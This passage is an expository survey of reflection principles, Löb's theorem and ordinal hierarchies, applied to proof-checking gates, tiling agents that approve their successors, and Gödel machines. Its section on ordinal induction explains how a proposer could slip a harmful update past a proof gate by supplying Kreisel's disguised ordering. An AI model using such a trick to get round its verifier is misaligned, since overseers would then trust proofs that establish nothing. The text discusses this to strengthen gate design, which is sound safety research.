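The axiom has to include "for every n". *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) distinguishes this kind of axiom, called uniform reflection, from local reflection, which has a separate axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ" for each sentence φ. Even all the local axioms together don't prove Goodstein's theorem. If PA proves φ, the axiom for φ adds nothing to PA. If PA doesn't prove φ, the axiom follows from "PA does not prove φ", which is a true Π1 sentence. Local reflection is therefore no stronger than PA with some true Π1 sentences added, and adding such sentences never makes a new function provably total.

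PA sometimes doesn't need the new axiom. Suppose PA proves that it has a proof for each case. According to Gadsby, PA then proves the claim for all cases exactly when a single finite set of PA's axioms is enough for all the separate proofs and PA can verify that it is. This is because PA proves uniform reflection for any fixed finite set of its axioms. For Goodstein sequences, no finite set is enough, because larger starting numbers need induction on more and more complicated formulas. A builder with a recipe for proving each case should therefore check whether the induction formulas get more complicated as the inputs grow. If they don't, the builder doesn't need a stronger theory.

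PA with one round of uniform reflection still can't prove that Buchholz's hydra, which grows in both width and height, always dies.

### Reflection, ordinals and set theory

A builder could instead add induction up to ε₀, or move to set theory. Over PA, induction up to ε₀ for all formulas is equivalent to uniform reflection for all formulas. PA proves induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, and weak arithmetic can prove this fact, so the three-line argument also derives induction up to ε₀ from uniform reflection. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved the converse in 1968.

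To accept reflection, a person has to believe that PA's theorems are true, which most people who use PA already do. But reflection doesn't explain why a particular program stops, and the builder still needs the recipe for the separate proofs. Induction up to ε₀ depends on the claim that Cantor normal forms can't descend forever. That takes some work to see, but the builder can then use a ranking function directly.

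Set theory proves both principles. ZFC proves that the set of natural numbers exists and satisfies PA's axioms, and that everything PA proves is therefore true. It also proves many termination claims that PA with one round of reflection cannot. But relying on ZFC requires believing in very large infinite sets, most of which have nothing to do with the program.

These routes could in principle lead to theories that disagree about whether a program halts, but so far they haven't. Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, reports that the theories mathematicians use can be ranked by strength, and that the strong extensions of set theory agree on arithmetical statements even where they contradict each other about infinite sets. Logicians can construct artificial theories that can't be ranked this way. Nobody has a precise definition of a "natural" theory, so this agreement is an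 observation, not a theorem. Jeon and Walsh (2023), in *Generalized Ordinal Analysis and Reflection Principles in Set Theory*, avoid the term by proving that, for a broad class of set theories, a comparison based on reflection gives the same order as one based on ordinals.

### Adding reflection again and again

PA with a reflection principle is also a formal theory, and it can't prove reflection for itself. In his doctoral work of the 1930s, Turing studied sequences of such extensions. T₀ is PA, and each successor theory is the previous one plus the axiom that the previous one is consistent. T_ω combines all the theories with finite indices, T_(ω+1) adds the axiom that T_ω is consistent, and so on through the ordinals.

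A difficulty arises at T_(ω+1) because the sentence "T_ω is consistent" has to refer to a program that lists T_ω's infinitely many axioms. Two programs can list the same axioms without PA being able to prove that they do.

Turing showed that this makes the progression far too powerful. In a simplified version of his argument, let φ be any true Π1 sentence "for every n, a(n)". A program can list the axioms of T_ω while checking a(0), a(1), a(2) and so on, and add the axiom 0 = 1 if a check fails. Since φ is true, no check fails and the program lists exactly the axioms of T_ω. But PA proves that if φ were false, the listed theory would be inconsistent. So the axiom "the theory that this program lists is consistent" implies φ, and the theory with number ω + 1 proves φ.

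Every true safety claim φ is therefore provable after ω + 1 steps, given a suitable description of the steps. Turing called this theorem "of no value", because anyone who picks the description must already know that φ is true. The consistency axioms therefore give no new reason to believe φ.

In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that such progressions prove every true sentence of arithmetic if they use uniform reflection instead of consistency. Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler proofs and work out how many steps are needed. For termination claims, ω steps are sometimes too few, but ω + 1 are always enough if we choose the description to suit the claim. Feferman also found single paths through the ordinal notations along which reflection proves all arithmetical truths. Walsh explains that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths.

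The same problem affects induction along ordinals. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024), in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, describe an example of Kreisel's. Arrange the natural numbers in their usual order, unless some check a(n) fails. If n is the first failure, put all the numbers after n in reverse:

0, 1, 2, …, n, …, n + 3, n + 2, n + 1

If φ is true, this is the usual order, of type ω. If φ is false, then n + 1, n + 2, n + 3, … is an infinite descending sequence. So the assumption that the ordering has no infinite descending sequence implies φ. For example, if φ is "ZFC is consistent", then induction along an ordering of type ω, the shortest infinite type, proves φ.

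This is a practical problem for a gate that lets a proposer choose the ordering for a ranking function. A proposer could take φ to be "this update never does harm", supply Kreisel's ordering, and derive φ by induction along it. If the update is harmful, the ordering isn't an ordinal and the proof establishes nothing. No algorithm can reject all such orderings and accept all the genuine ones, because it could then be used to decide every Π1 sentence. The gate therefore has to require a proof that the ordering never descends forever, which again needs a strong enough theory.

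Allowing only orderings in which a computer can compare two numbers quickly doesn't help. Beklemishev and Pakhomov give a version of Kreisel's example in which the comparison takes only slightly more than linear time. They also tried orderings that finite automata can recognise, and concluded that this doesn't solve the problem either. Logicians agree that Cantor normal forms are a natural notation for ε₀, but they have no general definition of a natural notation.

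Turing suggested fixing one good notation in advance. The number of steps then does measure strength. Walsh describes a scale that counts how many times one must add a consistency statement to a weak base theory to get a given theory's Π1 theorems. On this scale, PA is at ε₀ and PA plus "PA is consistent" is at ε₀·2. But everything provable along one fixed notation belongs to a single formal theory, and Gödel's theorems apply to that theory too.

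### Who checks the proof checker

A builder who wants a theory stronger than PA will probably use a proof assistant, whose logic is already stronger. The proof is only as trustworthy as that logic and the program that implements it. Several groups have verified proof assistants, sometimes using the same one they were verifying.

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which can talk about functions, functions of functions, and so on. Only its kernel, about 400 lines of code, can create theorems, so mistakes in the rest of the program can't produce false ones. In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, verified a detailed model of this kernel within HOL Light itself. HOL can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so Harrison proved two neighbouring results:

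- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent. The axiom provides a collection large enough to contain the natural numbers, all sets of natural numbers, all sets of those sets, and so on. Ordinary set theory proves that there is such a collection.
- HOL without any extra axiom proves the consistency of HOL *minus* its axiom of infinity. Every type can then be finite, so an ordinary infinite set has room for all of them.

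The second result is more useful than it looks, because almost all the bugs found in HOL systems concerned the renaming of variables, and those bugs led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. However, Harrison's model left out the rules for introducing definitions, and one of the bugs in early versions of HOL was in those rules.

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues filled this gap. Working in HOL4, a related proof assistant, they proved that all the inference rules, including the ones for definitions, derive only valid statements from valid statements. The proof needs no new axiom, because they don't claim that the axioms have a model. Where they need a sufficiently large universe of sets, they state it as an explicit assumption in the theorem. They also produced a verified kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a formal definition.

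The successor to this work is Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar prove that every theorem the system's machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic. They carried out the whole proof in HOL4, so anyone who relies on it also relies on HOL4 and on the processor behaving as the model describes.

The MetaCoq project used Rocq, formerly called Coq, to verify a type checker for a large part of Rocq's own logic. The proof assumes as an axiom that every computation in that logic finishes. Rocq can't be expected to prove this axiom, because the axiom implies that the logic is consistent.

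Lean was at an earlier stage in 2024. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete second checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Lean's main mathematical library and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original C++ checker. Carneiro had only begun to prove the new checker correct. Even without that proof, a second checker is useful because the two programs are unlikely to share a bug.

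None of these projects proves a logic consistent without assuming something beyond it. Reflection also requires such an assumption. To build a reflection principle for HOL, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) had to assume something comparable to the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that ZFC can't prove it exists.

### Does every theory need another one behind it?

A sceptic can ask what justifies each extra assumption. If the answer is a proof of the assumption's consistency, that proof needs a still stronger theory, which needs its own justification, and so on without end. If only a formal proof could justify trusting a theory, nobody would be justified in trusting any theory.

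People trust PA because they understand what the natural numbers are, they can see that the axioms hold for them and that the rules of inference preserve truth, and generations of mathematicians have found no contradiction. This trust never depended on a formal consistency proof, and a proof within PA would have added little, since an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency. The same reasons support the reflection principle, because if the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, then the theorems are true. A builder who lets a gate act on PA's termination proofs already relies on those proofs being right, so it would be odd to refuse an axiom which states that they are.

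This reply is less convincing for stronger theories. Understanding the natural numbers is no reason to believe in inaccessible cardinals, and mathematicians have much less experience with them. The regress hardly matters for Goodstein sequences, because the builder needs to go only one step beyond PA.

The reply also works better for people than for gates. A gate that extends its own theory needs a rule for when to do so. A program can't follow a rule such as "add reflection whenever the current theory seems trustworthy", but a precise rule brings back the problem of choosing an ordinal notation. It is safer for the builder to decide on each extension and for the gate to use a fixed theory between extensions.

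An inconsistent logic is probably not the biggest risk. In slides on the HOL Light project, Harrison (2006) sets out a "robust view" that proof assistants do have bugs, but these are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of results people care about, and mistakes in the specification or the model are more likely. The builder of a self-modifying system should therefore worry less about whether ZFC is consistent and more about whether the formal definition of harm covers everything it should.

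A bug in HOL Light could have caused it to accept an invalid proof that its own kernel is correct. Harrison considers it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in just this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to be checked in Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal design.

### Can PA vouch for itself after all?

The logician Sergei Artemov denies that a theory needs a stronger one to establish its consistency. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that the sentence in Gödel's second theorem is not what David Hilbert meant by consistency. Hilbert wanted to know that no actual, finite derivation ends in a contradiction. On Artemov's reading, this is a series of claims, one for each number n, that n is not a PA proof of 0 = 1. To prove the series, PA needs a program that turns each n into a PA proof of the nth claim,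 and a single PA proof that the program always succeeds. Artemov calls such a pair a selector proof, and PA has one for this series.

The earlier argument that PA can prove it has all these separate proofs supplies such a program, but that argument would work even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov rejects it as contrived and uses a different program. Given a PA proof n, the program finds the most complicated formula in it. PA can't define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity. The program uses the definition that covers the most complicated formula to show, line by line, that every formula in the proof is true, so the last line can't be 0 = 1, which is false.

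This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) explains that the theorem excludes only proofs in which a single finite part of PA is enough for every n. Here, more complicated proofs need more complicated definitions of truth and therefore more axioms.

So people disagree only about whether Artemov's mathematics should be called a proof of consistency, not about whether it is correct. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) accepts that his work vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent. The mathematician Timothy Chow disagrees. In *Forward* (2019), a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, he points out that logicians had long known similar results, such as that ZF proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms.

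Chow also objects to Artemov's case against the usual consistency sentence. Artemov calls that sentence too strong because it fails only in structures with additional "numbers", where the "proof" of 0 = 1 is one of the extra numbers, not a real proof. Chow replies that the same argument would disqualify almost any general statement of arithmetic, such as "no three whole-number cubes add up to 42". (This was an open problem when Chow wrote, and was disproved later that year.) If PA couldn't prove such a statement, the statement would also fail only for additional "numbers", but nobody would conclude that it had the wrong meaning.

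The philosopher Riki Heck raised the more serious problem that Σ₁-induction proves this kind of "consistency" for every theory that contains a little arithmetic, including PA plus the axiom 0 = 1. Artemov answered in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that this was a misunderstanding, since his paper had considered that notion only to reject it. Heck replied that the proof Artemov did endorse is just an informal version of the same thing. Artemov later held that a selector proof counts only if it comes from a meaningful informal argument, and noted that the usual approach also needs informal judgement to exclude trick definitions such as Rosser's. That comparison is fair, but under his position the informal argument is what separates a consistent theory from an inconsistent one, and a proof checker can't assess that argument.

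Gadsby takes no side on what consistency means, but proves a result that suggests the formal part of Artemov's argument establishes rather little. For any property that a routine check can decide, PA has a selector proof that every number has the property exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then every number has the property". For Artemov's series, this condition is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which is trivially provable.

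Artemov also claims that these results remove a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI, but they don't remove the one that a gate faces. Suppose the gate's theory is PA and the agent does harm only if its input is a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. To approve this agent before deployment, the gate needs a single proof that covers all inputs. By Artemov's account, selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so they can't supply that proof. If the gate can examine each input as it arrives, it doesn't need a selector proof, because it can check whether the input is a proof of 0 = 1.

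## Proving that a successor can be trusted

An agent that replaces itself has to approve all of its successor's decisions in advance, with a single proof, because it will be gone when the successor makes them. A gate that stays in place can instead check each proof as it arrives.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents in this position. They want agents to "tile", which means that each agent approves a successor built on the same principles and with the same goal, that successor approves another, and so on indefinitely.

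The reason for using proofs is that small risks add up over many rewrites. If tests leave each rewrite with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 rewrites is about 63 per cent. Proofs from true axioms don't add a new risk with every rewrite. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent has to assume prior probabilities for its environment, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. That objection is fair for weather or human behaviour, but the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found concerns the successor's code, which the parent can read in full.

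### The parent's argument

In the model, an agent has a goal and a formal theory T. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action will meet the goal. Starting a successor is also an action, so the parent needs a proof that starting the successor will meet the goal. The natural proof goes like this, where T′ is the successor's theory:

1. If the parent starts the successor, the successor will take some action b.
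2. The successor's code lets it take b only after it has found a proof in T′ of "if the successor takes b, the goal is met".
3. So T′ proves "if the successor takes b, the goal is met".
4. So if the successor takes b, the goal is met.
5. The successor takes b, so the goal is met.

The parent can establish the first three lines by reading the successor's code. (Line 1 holds if, for example, the successor has a slow but certain method to use when it finds nothing better.) Line 4 goes from "the successor proved it" to "it is true". Let φ(b) stand for "if the successor takes b, the goal is met". The parent then needs T to prove

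∀b (T′ proves φ(b) → φ(b))

This is a reflection principle for T′, restricted to one formula.

The parent wouldn't need line 4 if it could work out which action the successor will take and prove that this action is good. But a successor is usually built to find better actions than the parent can. Anyone who could foresee every move of a stronger chess program would already play as well as the program does. A parent therefore can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail and has to reason about the successor in general terms. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, as MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains.

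### Löb's theorem

Suppose the parent and successor use the same theory, so T′ is T. Let □A mean "T proves A". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The proof uses three facts about theories such as PA:

- If T proves X, then T proves □X, because T can check the proof.
- T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), because joining a proof of X → Y to a proof of X gives a proof of Y.
- T proves □X → □□X, which states the first fact inside T.

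It also uses a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → A). Gödel's method of constructing a sentence about its own provability supplies L. Now assume that T proves □A → A. Then T also proves each of the following:

1. □L → □(□L → A), because T proves that L implies □L → A, and T can verify that it proves this.
2. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 1 and the second fact.
3. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
4. □L → □A, from lines 2 and 3.
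5. □L → A, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because line 5 is equivalent to L.
7. □L, because T has just proved L.
8. A, from lines 5 and 7.

If A is "0 = 1", then □A → A is equivalent to "T is consistent". By the theorem, T proves its own consistency only if it proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The parent needs T to prove ∀b (□φ(b) → φ(b)). Let A be the sentence ∀b φ(b), which means that the goal is met whatever the successor does. If T proves A, then T proves φ(b) for each b, so by the principle the parent needs, each φ(b) is true, which is A. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves □A → A and, by Löb's theorem, A itself. T can therefore support line 4 only if it already proves that the goal is met whatever the successor does. If the parent expects good results only because the successor acts on proofs, it has no other way to prove this.

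The consequence is even odder for the agent that Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyse. One part of this agent, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of a fallback action, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback action if the proof is invalid. To approve a successor of the same design, the parent has to prove that:

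- the rewrite will put the successor in control;
- the successor's fallback would do at least as well as the parent's own;
- any comparison of actions that the successor's theory proves is true.

If both agents use T, then by Löb's theorem T proves the last of these only if it also proves that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback in every situation. That would be true only if the fallback were the worst possible policy.

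Fallenstein and Soares note that T can include the missing principle as an axiom about T itself, but T then proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. An agent that used it could prove that any action was good.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The parent only has to judge one program, whose code it knows completely, so the difficulty does not come from undecidability. Someone who believes T's theorems are true can see that the successor is as trustworthy as the parent.

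Löb's theorem rules out only one argument for trusting the successor. The proof about a fixed filter, for instance, doesn't rely on anything that the program behind the filter proves. Researchers have also tried other ways to avoid line 4. In *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025), for example, the parent proves that safety proofs will exist in future instead of proving safety directly.

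### Knowledge, belief and short proofs

The proof of Löb's theorem doesn't use numbers, so it also applies to other notions that obey the same rules. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads □ as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". The most widely used logic of knowledge has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. This logic also implies that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. If the agent can form the sentence L, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. The standard logic of belief becomes inconsistent in a similar way, because it requires beliefs to be consistent.

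Defenders of these logics can reply that L isn't in their formal languages. Ahrenbach answers that this makes the logics unsuitable for human-like agents, and points out that logicians often add common knowledge, which refers to itself. That example doesn't support the objection, because the standard logic of knowledge remains consistent when common knowledge is added. But the objection does apply to a program that can do arithmetic and reason about its own code, because Gödel's method then produces L.

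If the successor accepts only proofs up to a fixed length, T can prove what the parent needs by checking every possible text up to that length. For a limit of 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 100, there are about 10^2,000 such texts. Whenever one of them is a valid proof of φ(b) for some action b, that text also serves as T's proof of φ(b). No computer could finish this search, so the parent would need a shorter argument that works for any limit.

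Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem restricts such arguments. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents it for a claim φₖ that may depend on a proof-length limit k. If T proves that, for all large k, φₖ is true whenever it has a proof of length at most k, then for all large enough k, T proves φₖ itself with a proof of length at most k. So again, T can justify trusting short proofs in general only where the claims are already provable.

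The bounded theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes DupocBot, a program that cooperates with an opponent if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent will cooperate. When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, it is clear from the code that a proof of cooperation would lead both copies to cooperate. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists once the limit on proof length is large enough, so both copies find it and cooperate.

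### Checking a proof and trusting a prover

Löb's theorem still allows a parent to accept a proof that it can see. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. If the assistant sends a complete proof of A, the machine can check it line by line. The machine then has its own proof of A and can act on A.

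If the assistant reports only that it has proved A, the machine can conclude that A is provable (□A), but not that A is true. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it can already predict that the proof will pass. This may be impossible in practice, because a short argument can show that a proof exists even when the proof is far too long to check.

Weaver shows that gaps remain if the designers only tell the machine to treat "T proves A" as permission for any action that A would permit. For example, the machine might prove "A, or T proves A" without being able to prove either half. If T is sound, A is true in both cases, but the rule doesn't let the machine act. The designers also can't tell the machine to ignore the words "T proves" wherever they occur. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Removing the references to proof turns this into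 "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Approving a successor is harder than accepting one reported theorem, because the parent has to vouch for every judgement the successor might make. The successor can't send its proofs in advance, since they will depend on situations that haven't come up yet. If the successor reads just 100 bits before it acts, it could face about 10^30 different situations. The parent would need a proof for each of them, or a general argument that again relies on line 4.

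Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. It can search for proofs by any method, while the first agent checks each proof and takes the action. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that some of the code can't be rewritten. The builder can still rely on the theory in the checker, and the first agent never has to approve an independent successor. But every action has to wait for the checker, and the agent can't replace the checker with a better one.

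### Successors with weaker theories

The parent's argument works if the successor uses a weaker theory for which T can prove the principle that line 4 needs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff build a hierarchy of theories for this purpose. T+0 is T itself. T+1 adds uniform reflection for T, which extends that principle to every formula φ. T+2 adds uniform reflection for T+1, and so on. T+ω combines the axioms of all the finite levels. These theories begin a progression like those Turing and Feferman studied, but here each agent in a chain uses one of the theories.

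An agent at level α can use line 4 for a successor at any lower level, because its theory contains the reflection principle for every lower level. By Löb's theorem, it can't use line 4 for a successor at its own level. It also can't use it for a successor at a higher level. A higher theory proves everything that the agent's own theory proves, so a reflection principle for the higher theory would imply one for the agent's own.

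Fallenstein and Soares take ZFC as T and start an agent at level 7. It can approve a successor at level 6, which can approve one at level 5, so the agent can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches ZFC. The agent at level 0 could still approve a successor that used PA, since ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true, but this would again mean moving to a weaker theory. (All the finite levels are consistent if ZFC is consistent together with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal.)

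Starting at level ω seems to offer more room, because the agent can then approve a successor at any finite level. Suppose it picks level 3:

| Agent | Theory | Levels it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| The original | T+ω | 0, 1, 2, 3 and every other finite level |
| Its successor | T+3 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| The next | T+2 | 0 and 1 |
| The next | T+1 | 0 |
| The last | T+0 | None |

This chain has four successors. The original could instead have picked level 1,000,000, which would have allowed 1,000,001 successors. But it has to pick some finite level, and that level limits the number of remaining rewrites. The two-counter program that needed the rank ω·a + b behaves the same way, because the user can choose any number, but the program then has to count down from it.

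The agent can't avoid the choice by letting its successor pick the level later. Such a successor could act on a proof from T+n for any n. Every proof in T+ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in T+n for some n. The successor would therefore be equivalent to one that uses T+ω, which the original can't approve.

### What the successor loses at each level

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use Goodstein sequences and hydras to show that successors lose the ability to prove real mathematical theorems. A long chain might be acceptable if they lost only artificial sentences. When T is PA, an agent at level 1 can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 and that Hercules always defeats the hydra. PA proves each case separately, and the agent's reflection principle lets it infer the general claim. The agent's successor at level 0 can't prove either theorem.

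Suppose the agent at level 1 considers a program that takes a hydra from a user, plays the battle to the end and then switches off a motor. The agent can prove that the program will always switch off the motor eventually. Its successor, which may have a much faster computer, would have to reject the same program because it could not prove this.

For every finite level, there is a program that the theory at that level can't prove always halts, but the theory one level up can. The program D described earlier always halts if a given theory is sound for termination claims, but that theory can't prove that D always halts. For example, T+6 can prove that T+5 is sound in this sense, and therefore that the version of D for T+5 always halts, but T+5 can't.

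These losses depend on the kind of reflection that each level adds. If every level added only the axiom that the level below is consistent, no level could prove Goodstein's theorem, since true safety axioms never make a new function provably total. Such levels would be enough for an agent whose goal is a safety claim of the form "no step is ever harmful", because a consistent theory can't prove a false claim of this kind. But by Gödel's second theorem, each successor would still need a weaker theory than its parent.

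How much a lost level matters in practice also depends on the base theory. If T is ZFC, even the agent at level 0 can prove Goodstein's theorem, and few programs that anyone wants to run are likely to need the higher levels. Running out of levels is then a more serious problem than losing any particular theorem, because the last agent in the chain can't use this argument to approve another successor with the same theory.

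### What a Gödel machine has to assume

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies the same idea to rewrites of its own code. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment, the rewards and costs, and the utility function. Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove that switching now is better than keeping the present code. Keeping the present code includes continuing the search, so the comparison covers every rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative.

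Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it needs the stronger assumption that whatever the machine proves about utility is true. Consistent axioms can still be false. For example, if an axiom states that an instruction takes one cycle when it takes two, the machine might prove that a rewrite is beneficial when the rewrite actually slows it down.

The machine also has to reason about its own later proofs. Schmidhuber says that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites that it affects, because their consequences are part of the expected utility. This correctly describes what the machine has to prove, but it doesn't make the proof easier. If the new program will also rewrite itself whenever it finds a suitable proof, the natural argument is that the later rewrites will be beneficial because those proofs will be right. This argument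 repeats the step in line 4. The machine can't prove that its axioms are sound, although people who study it can assume that they are.

Even a simple speed-up can run into this problem. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the small effort of the change. But a faster searcher gets through more proofs before time runs out, so it may carry out rewrites that the slower one would never have reached. To show that the speed-up is worthwhile, the machine has to show that those additional rewrites won't do damage. It could check all the additional proofs one by one, but then it would be doing the work the faster searcher was meant to do.

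It is easier to prove that a successor can be trusted when the successor no longer relies on proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. It can work out exactly what a simple lever-pressing program will do. It doesn't need to predict what its proof searcher would otherwise have found, because nothing can earn more than the maximum.

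A proposal is also much easier to compare with a simple fallback, such as doing nothing. Fallenstein and Soares point out that their agent essentially becomes a Gödel machine if its fallback is to keep searching for proofs in later steps. The suggester must then show that its proposal is at least as good as whatever that search would achieve, which they expect to be very difficult.

Recent systems inspired by the Gödel machine don't look for such proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code, comparing versions by their performance on software tasks. They found that an agent's own score doesn't reliably predict how well its later versions will improve, so they judge an agent by the performance of its descendants. This doesn't require the agent to trust its own theory.

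### Does the obstacle stand in the way of AI?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't expect the Löbian obstacle to prevent anyone from building AI. In the online discussion of their report, Yudkowsky wrote that whoever builds a "Friendly" AI, one that reliably keeps goals that are good for people, will have dealt with the problem by then, perhaps as a side effect of other work. When announcing the report, Yudkowsky also described its contents as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". MIRI similarly wrote in its 2015 summary that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

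Yudkowsky justifies studying the problem anyway with an analogy to chess. Someone who can't describe how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power has probably misunderstood the game, even though such a description is far from a working chess program. Similarly, someone who can't say how an agent with unlimited computing power should approve its successor probably doesn't understand stable self-modification. Yudkowsky concedes that the analogy may not hold.

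A critic in the same discussion replied that AI could take so many forms that work on any one model is very unlikely to be relevant. This is a good reason not to expect the solutions to carry over directly, but a weaker reason not to study the obstacle itself. Löb's theorem applies to any agent that acts on formal proofs and can reason about its own theory, whatever else its design includes.

Agents that act on probabilities need a separate analysis. In ordinary logic, a proof remains valid whatever the agent learns later, so a parent can rely on one without knowing what its successor will discover. A probability estimate can change with the next observation, so an action that looked good to the parent may look bad to the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give only a crude extension of their model to probabilities and expected utility, and leave open how such an agent should decide whether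 to modify itself.

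## How many trusted successors a chain can have

Agents in the hierarchy T+α run out of successors because every handover lowers the level, and the levels are ordinals, which cannot decrease forever. Whether another design can avoid this depends on which of the successor's claims the parent has to trust. Every chain ends if the parent must trust everything its successor might come to know about ordinals, but endless chains exist if it only has to trust claims that some program is safe, or claims that some program always halts.

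### Ranking agents by the ordinals they know

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, proves that chains must end for one kind of idealised agent. Such an agent knows a fact if it would list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. It also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent is truthful if everything it knows is true.

Alexander ranks these agents with the help of programs that print other programs. Take the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs to the set whenever everything it prints belongs to the set. Alexander calls the members intuitive ordinal notations, but "ordinal programs" is shorter. Each one stands for the smallest ordinal that is larger than the ordinals of all the programs it prints:

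- "End" prints nothing, so it stands for 0.
- "Print('End')" prints the program for 0, so it stands for 1.
- "Print('Print('End')')" stands for 2.
- A loop that prints all of these programs one after another, without ever stopping, stands for ω.
- A program that prints this loop stands for ω + 1.

A program that prints its own text is not an ordinal program, because the set of ordinal programs is as small as possible and nothing forces that program into it. More generally, suppose we start with a program, pick one of the programs it prints, then pick one of the programs that one prints, and so on. The first program is an ordinal program if this process always ends, whatever we pick.

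An agent's level is the smallest ordinal larger than the ordinals of all the programs it knows to be ordinal programs. For example, if an agent recognises a program for every ordinal below ε₀ but none for ε₀ or above, its level is ε₀.

Now suppose that a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y, and that X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. Alexander's theorem is that X then has a higher level than Y. The proof is short:

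1. Let P be a program that prints everything Y would list if told to spend eternity listing ordinal programs. X can write P because it knows Y's code.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that P prints only ordinal programs. It therefore knows that P is an ordinal program too.
3. So X's level is higher than the ordinal of P.
4. The ordinal of P is the smallest one larger than the ordinals of all the programs Y would list, which is Y's level.

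X only has to paste Y's code into a general program for simulating agents, without running Y, which might take far too long. Choosing the successor at random doesn't help either. If X knows that Y will be one of several agents and that Y will be truthful, then X knows that all of them are truthful, so the theorem applies to each.

Since ordinals can't decrease forever, there is no infinite chain of truthful agents in which each creates the next, knows its code and knows that it is truthful. Alexander compares this to the hydra game. A successor may be faster than its parent and better at practical problems, just as a hydra grows new heads, but the successor's ordinal is still smaller.

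### Does the level measure intelligence?

Alexander calls an agent's level its intelligence. One reason for doing so is that naming ever larger ordinals takes pattern recognition and invention. Anyone who knows a technique can repeat it, but going further requires a new one. No agent can master the whole scale, because a program that listed all the ordinal programs would itself be an ordinal program. It would then have to print itself, and so stand for an ordinal larger than its own.

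But the level leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. Making an agent a million times faster doesn't change its level, because the definition allows every agent unlimited time. Alexander accepts that an agent could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) used the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system designs a more intelligent one. That conclusion is too strong, because a successor with a lower level could still be much better at science, engineering or designing AI, which are the abilities an intelligence explosion would need.

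Another result in the same paper doesn't depend on what the level measures. One agent "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. There is no infinite sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next. For this to hold, the agents need to know only one fact about ordinals, which is that a program that prints only ordinal programs is itself an ordinal program. They don't need addition or multiplication, so the limit doesn't come from sentences that refer to their own provability, as Löb's theorem does.

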